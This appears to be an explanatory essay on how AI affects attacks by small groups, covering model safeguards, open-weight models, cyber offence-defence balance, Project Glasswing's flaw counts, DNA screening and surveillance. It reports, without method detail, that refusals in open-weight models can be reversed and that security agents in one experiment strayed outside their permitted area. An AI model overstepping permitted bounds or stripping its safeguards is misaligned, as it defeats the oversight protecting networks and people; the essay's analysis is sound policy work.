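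Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called filters check what goes in and out, and can block an answer the model would have given. Developers also monitor accounts and ban those whose behaviour looks harmful over days or weeks, which is a slower process. Determined users sometimes get past all of these measures. The measures still slow attackers down, as refusals did for many of RAND's participants, and a beginner who meets enough obstacles may give up.

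Companies can also restrict who gets a model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Under such verified access, users show who they are and why they need the model, and may then get help that it would refuse to unverified users. Anthropic restricted the advanced biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5 for similar reasons.

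Identity checks and withheld models hinder small actors more than states. A state can train its own model, pressure a company based on its territory or try to steal the weights. Pilz and colleagues consider such theft a risk from states and major terrorist groups. A lone attacker has to apply to the company for access, like everyone else, and give a name. Closed models with strict controls could therefore shift power away from harmful small groups, even while making legitimate users more productive.

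Much of the burden of these controls falls on honest small teams. Suppose a company receives 1 million requests about viruses, of which 100 come from people who mean harm. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore stops 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests came from someone who meant harm. A drug company can negotiate an exemption, but a student or a two-person firm that tests websites for security flaws may have no institution to vouch for them and no one to handle the paperwork. If only established organisations can register, the controls also widen the gap between large organisations and honest small ones.

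For such teams, open-weight models are a real alternative. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that companies can use them to examine code and records that must not leave their own systems. Attackers can also run these models on their own systems. UK AISI explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, which a developer loses when it publishes the weights. Trained refusals remain, but people with the weights can often reverse them. In the institute's own tests, the safeguards on recent open models offered little resistance. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks for UK AISI and CAISI.

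Open models also limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success without AI, 20% with the best open model and 30% with the best closed model if it never refused. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would lower the attacker's chance from 30% to 20%, but its developer could not prevent the 15-point increase that the open model provides. The longer open models lag behind closed ones, the more a closed developer's safeguards can prevent. Once an open model catches up, those safeguards do almost nothing to stop people who can run it, though they still stop people who don't know it exists or can't get it to work.

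## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Once a small group has a capable model, the harm it can do depends on how defenders have used their own models. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed for a successful defence. In computer security, AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them. In biology, defence depends on physical goods that take months or years to make.

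### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They concluded that increasing investment on both sides tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a defending army with few soldiers leaves gaps in its line where an invader can concentrate its forces, but those gaps close once both sides have enough soldiers.

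Their model of software works the same way. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. Each side finds flaws at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table applies this to a program with 10 flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column instead assumes that the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds.

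| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender finds more than half the flaws, more searching leaves the attacker with fewer. The decline starts at the same point for a small group that searches a quarter as hard as the defender, although the group never has more than about 0.6 usable flaws.

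This later advantage depends on defenders repairing enough of the flaws they find. If they repair half or fewer, extra searching by both sides never reduces the number of flaws the attacker can use.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, an overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe say would favour the defender. New code makes defence harder because some of it will contain flaws, and the developers Demirer and colleagues studied wrote about 17 times as much code with AI as before. Defenders reach the safe end of the table only if they find and repair flaws faster than programmers add them.

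### Detection, deception and cost

Researchers who study cyber conflict disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects it to help defenders more. He argues that AI is much better at detection, which defenders rely on, than at deception, which attackers rely on. AI makes attackers more efficient, but he sees little evidence that it lets them do things they couldn't do before. For example, hacktivists needed more than 1,000 prompts to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government using AI. A month earlier, a group of hackers had stolen more than 15 times as much without AI.

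Maschmeyer thinks the defender's advantage grows with the stakes, because large organisations have more data for detecting intruders. He therefore expects conflict between states to become less intense while crime against poorly protected targets gets worse.

Some evidence since April 2026 counts against him. He argued that AI becomes less useful and more likely to fail as an attack gets more complex, but GPT-6.2 Astra later completed AISI's hardest simulated intrusion in every run. The simulated network had no security team, however, so the result doesn't show that AI can deceive a competent one. His distinction between efficiency and effectiveness also fits the October 2026 campaign against online shops, which did a lot of damage despite failing against most of its targets.

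In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) agrees that AI has helped defenders on balance so far but gives reasons why that could change, including cost. The strongest models need a lot of computing power, and a defender has to check everything while an attacker can choose where to look. If a thorough search costs $100 per system, a company with 10,000 systems pays $1 million, while an attacker who picks 50 of them pays $5,000. Defenders can share some of this cost, because one repair to a common program protects everyone who installs it.

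Withers also worried about AI that could carry out a whole attack without human help. Agents have since done this in AISI's tests. His other concern is reliability. A hospital can't use a security agent that occasionally shuts down working equipment, whereas a criminal loses little if an agent damages the wrong machine. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, agents often strayed outside the permitted area, which would be a serious problem for a company defending its own network.

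In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how AI would affect each. He concluded that there is no single answer. Some of the arguments seem to contradict each other, such as that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every layer of defence. But both can be true of the same company, because it may have a thousand possible ways in but only a few paths from there to anything valuable. AI can help an attacker try more of the ways in and help the company monitor the paths.

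*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offense and defense, because the outcome depends on how each side responds to the other. It allows that AI and biotechnology may be partial exceptions. For cyberattacks, the most important response is for defenders to quickly fix the vulnerabilities they find.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

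In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start by letting about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. In June Anthropic began extending the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

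Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of what happened to these findings. By 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
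| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share may rise, because many of the reports were recent, but it was far below the one half at which defenders start to benefit in the simple model. (Some reports went to maintainers without outside review, so the stages don't follow strictly from one another.)

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, gives an even lower figure of 217 repairs, compared with Anthropic's total of 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and that neither count includes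 repairs that firms such as Microsoft make to their own products.

Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog of possible flaws is growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 repairs in early September. Over the next two months, AI found 11,813 more possible flaws and maintainers repaired 208, or about one repair for every 57 new findings.

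But many of those findings are probably not dangerous. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws also includes some that others had already reported and some that maintainers don't plan to fix.

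In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic has not released enough detail for anyone to check its claims.

Garrity points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. But the number would also be low if maintainers had repaired dangerous flaws before attackers found them, so it can't show whether the project prevented any attacks.

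Garrity's count of duplicates may be more informative. More than a fifth of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates, and he thinks this is because other people find the same flaws while reports wait. If he is right, this overlap helps defenders who fix flaws promptly, but an attacker with a similar tool could also find many of the flaws still in the queue.

People fix flaws faster when they own the code and can trust the reports they receive. Anthropic says business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. KIberblick runs a small service that checks each AI finding by hand before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

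A repair also protects nobody until users install it. Moody's, a credit rating agency, found in October 2026 that flaws under attack typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meanwhile, publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, which leaves users less time to update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox repairs into working attacks.

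### Strong and weak defenders

Organisations that write their own software and employ people to secure it are best placed to use AI for defence. Mozilla, for example, could find a flaw, check it, repair it and send the new version to its users. A dentist's office or a village council can't do any of this, and Lohn notes that smaller organisations can't afford large security teams or the most skilled staff.

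Weak defenders get some protection from strong ones. A small firm with automatic browser updates received Mozilla's 271 repairs without doing anything. Anthropic has also tried to spread the benefit. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers can have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code, although most get only the results, not direct use of the model. The company also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work.

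These measures help less with old equipment, badly configured accounts and custom software that nobody maintains. Public support has also shrunk in places. In September 2025 the US government stopped funding a service that had given thousands of state and local bodies free help with computer security, and the service began charging for membership.

Volunteer maintainers face the opposite problem, because they receive more reports than they can handle. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. KIberblick reports that curl now accepts reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because private ones had become an "avalanche". Each false report takes time away from a real one, and takes the maintainer far longer to check than it took the AI to produce.

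Most organisations are not large and well defended. If criminals move toward these weaker targets, successful attacks could rise even if Maschmeyer is right that AI favours defence.

Money and expertise don't guarantee protection either. In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways in, through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, and that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages.

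Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. The researchers did not get users' conversations with Claude, the company's AI code or its model weights. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

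Cathedral presented the case as a warning that ordinary office software can expose even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that the startup had exaggerated the case's significance for national security, broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme and not fully disclosed what it did. Cathedral said it had minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, head of security at another AI company, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He said the problem was serious and common, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

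Both accounts fit the view that strong defenders protect their most valuable assets well and their connections to suppliers less well. They also show that detection can come too late. Cutting off an intruder within a day might stop ransomware from spreading, but it can't undo the exposure of salary records that the intruder has already read. The case is weaker evidence about amateurs, because Cathedral sells AI security tools and its researchers, working under a bounty programme, had much less reason than criminals to fear arrest.

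### Biological defence needs physical goods

Programmers can copy a software fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but in biology every person needs a separate dose or mask. An attacker might need only one successful release of a contagious disease, while governments would have to protect whole populations. Hands-on work limits both sides, as Active Site's trial showed for beginners, but defenders have to do much more of it.

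The model of software flaws applies less well to vaccines, because defenders can work through the finite number of flaws in a program but can't prepare a vaccine for every possible disease agent. Defences that work against many agents, such as respirators and cleaner indoor air, come closer to protecting against all of them.

DNA screening is meant to stop an attack before it begins. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This gives attackers another step to complete, and it may hinder lone beginners most, because they have no institution to vouch for them. But attackers can get around screening if they find a single supplier that doesn't do it. In a 2023 test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised orders for fragments of a pandemic virus.

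In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign harmful proteins, without making any of them, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The update took months of private cooperation between companies, which was possible because friendly researchers had found the problem first.

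Rules on screening DNA orders are weaker than the screening technology. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen. That policy did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they had published no replacement by the end of the year. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and member governments still had to approve the proposal.

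If prevention fails, early warning helps a great deal. When infections double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days earlier means one eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. AI can continuously search genetic data from sewage or hospital samples for something unusual, but it can't collect the samples, pay for the laboratory work or make officials act on an uncertain warning.

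Vaccines show most clearly which parts of defence AI can speed up. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that produced the design instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time between the sequence's publication and the vaccine's authorisation. Most of the rest went on trials and manufacturing. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

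AI could shorten some of this by picking better candidates, planning trials or running factories more efficiently. It might also design vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, which governments could test and stockpile before an attack. That work would still need funding, and in August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna had made so quickly.

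Protective equipment needs no new science and works against diseases that nobody has identified yet. The difficulty is having enough of it on the first day of an outbreak. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the respirators the country would need in a severe pandemic. The adaptation buffer that Toner describes is most useful for this kind of preparation, because a government can buy respirators years before it knows which threat will arrive.

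### Finding small groups before they act

States can also use AI to find people who are planning an attack. Police often have more material than they can read. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and police eventually analysed about 115 million conversations. AI can translate such messages, link names across them and pick out the urgent ones. A group of three who meet in person leaves far less to analyse, so these gains are probably larger against big criminal networks than against tiny cells.

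Searching a whole population for people planning attacks is much harder than searching the messages of known suspects. Suppose 100 of a country's 50 million adults are planning an attack, and a program flags 90% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce 90 real leads and about 50,000 false ones. If each lead took 20 hours to check, the police would need about 600 officers working full time for a year to check them all.

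Police could instead run the same program on 10,000 people someone has already raised a concern about. If 50 of them are planners, it flags 45 of those and about 10 other people. Officers can check everyone flagged in a few weeks, and the search intrudes on far fewer people. But it misses the other 50 planners, whom nobody had noticed.

Past experience supports the narrower approach. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, examined a programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk. It could not identify a single investigation of a threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. AI might extract more from the same records than analysts could with the much weaker tools of that period, but it would not change how rare attack planners are.

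Many plots come to light because people talk. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, found that in 64% of cases the attackers had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. AI could lead to more of these warnings or fewer. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may pass conversations to the police when its reviewers see an imminent threat of serious harm to others. But someone who gets help from an open-weight model on private hardware may no longer need to tell anyone about the plan.

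All of this reduces privacy, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong. Many people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and may stop if they think the police could read what they write. Errors can also do serious harm. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter.

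Nick Bostrom suggested that if weapons of mass destruction became very easy to make, the world might need to put everyone under surveillance. Whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power, which is the danger that worries Amodei most. They could use the software to find the organisers of a protest as well as terrorist cells.

The European Union has tried to permit some of these uses and forbid others. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using AI to predict, solely from someone's profile or personality, that they will commit a crime. It also restricts live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. But the act does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security, and intelligence agencies do much of the searching for small violent groups.
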